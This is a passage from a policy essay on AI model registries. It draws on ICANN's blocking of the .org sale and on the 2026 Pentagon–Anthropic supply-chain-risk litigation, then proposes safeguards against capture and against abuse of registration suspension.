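ICANN could stop the sale because its contract required the registry to get written approval for a change of control. At first it seemed reluctant. Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group* quotes it as saying in December 2019 that it "does not have the authority" to act. Users protested, and ICANN received more than 30 letters. On 15 April 2020, California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits based in the state, including ICANN, wrote to urge it to refuse. ICANN refused on 30 April, mainly because of the debt and the loss of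 nonprofit status, according to its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020).

Murphy (2020) reported in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* that Ethos said the decision "sets a dangerous precedent". The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to be. That complaint has some merit, because the contract said only that ICANN must not withhold approval unreasonably, which left room to disagree about what was reasonable. A contract for an AI registry should prevent this dispute by letting the overseer refuse any sale, merger or loss of nonprofit status for any reason. It should also cover the operator's parent organisation, since the Internet Society, the parent in the .org case, had no contract with ICANN for .org.

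### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

An official with the power to suspend a model's registration (Hadfield's off-switch) could also threaten to use it to get something else. No government has yet had this power over frontier models, but a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how an official might use it.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 27 February. That label lets the government exclude suppliers that might spy on its systems or sabotage them. Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude. Anthropic did not agree. President Trump ordered all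 federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with it.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled on one designation on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that they didn't trust Anthropic, largely because of its statements to the press. Lin thought their conduct contradicted this, since Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national security,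 and an official told Anthropic just after the designation that a deal was "very close".

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In April the same judges had declined to block the designation while the case continued, giving more weight to military decisions during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

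Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. But Lin asked for evidence that Anthropic might really sabotage its model, while the appeals court left much more to the Secretary's judgement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order did.

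Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over a Pentagon label, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

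A suspended registration could do more damage than the Pentagon's label, because it would cut off every business customer in the country. The appeals court took almost seven months to rule on the designation, and many of M's customers would find another supplier in that time. An official who wanted a concession from A might therefore only need to mention suspension. Courts would probably defer less to a civilian registry than to the Pentagon in wartime. But supporters justify registries partly on national security grounds, and an agency could also argue national security in court.

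New York's law does not expressly authorize anyone to suspend a registration. But a developer may not operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, so an official could get a similar result by rejecting the developer's statement. Section 1428 sets no deadline for accepting a statement and no procedure for rejecting one. The office could set both by rule. For instance, a statement could count as current from the day of filing unless the office gave written reasons for rejecting it within ten days.

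A legislature that wants the agency to be able to halt a model by suspending its registration should limit that power to specified grounds, such as a false entry or a dangerous ability that tests have confirmed. The agency should have to notify the developer and hear its response first. In an emergency the agency could act at once, but the suspension would end after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The official who decides should not work for any department that buys AI, so that nobody can use a registration to win a contract dispute.

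### Safeguards against capture

The overseer's strongest protection against a captured private operator is the ability to replace it. ICANN did this with .org, which a commercial company, VeriSign, ran until the Public Interest Registry took over in 2003. However, an overseer that could dismiss the operator at any time could use that threat to demand favours, so the contract should run for a fixed term, perhaps five years, and list the grounds for ending it early. This safeguard suits a nonprofit or an industry consortium, but replacing a government agency usually takes legislation, and replacing an international body may take a new treaty.

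A successor also needs the records. Anyone can copy the public list, but another organisation needs to hold an encrypted copy of the confidential entries, with a key that no single holder can use alone. One method divides the key into three parts, any two of which are enough to recover it. Suppose the key is 42. The operator picks a random number, 7, and calculates 42 + 7*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 49, 56 and 63. It keeps the first result and gives the others to the overseer and a court. If the operator later refuses to cooperate, the overseer and the court subtract 56 from 63 to find the 7, then subtract 7 twice from 56 to get 42. A single part is compatible with any key. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The copy would protect a nonprofit's records in a dispute like AFRINIC's and stop a new administration from quietly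 deleting an agency's records.

Fixed-term funding helps any operator that depends on governments. A five-year grant would outlast a US president's four-year term, though a legislature could still repeal it. The overseer would be unable to punish poor work by cutting the budget, which is another reason to be able to change operators.

Published rules make favouritism easier to prove. If the operator had to publish its reasons, without naming the developer, each time it excused a late entry, an auditor could check whether it treated similar cases alike. This matters most in a consortium, where the largest members might expect special treatment and outsiders see the least. The overseer should choose and pay the auditor, and change firms every few years. One expert in Wei and colleagues' paper noted that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they examine. The danger for a consortium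 is real, since brokers have persuaded arbitrators to delete thousands of complaints from their industry's register.

If A appeals against a duty to file, it should still have to file during the appeal. Otherwise it could delay for years, as AFRINIC's opponent did. But if A appeals against a suspension, M should normally stay registered until a judge rules, because a long suspension could ruin A even if it won. If a government agency runs the registry, developers can already challenge its decisions in court. Appeals against a private operator's decisions should go first to a public agency, as brokers' appeals do. An international body with legal immunity would need its own independent tribunal.

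A government agency is the hardest operator to protect from politicians, because they appoint its head, set its budget and can rewrite its rules. Its best protections are tight legal limits on what it can do to a registrant and courts that act quickly. Politicians would have much less power to misuse if the agency could only keep a list and fine late filers than if it could switch off a model.
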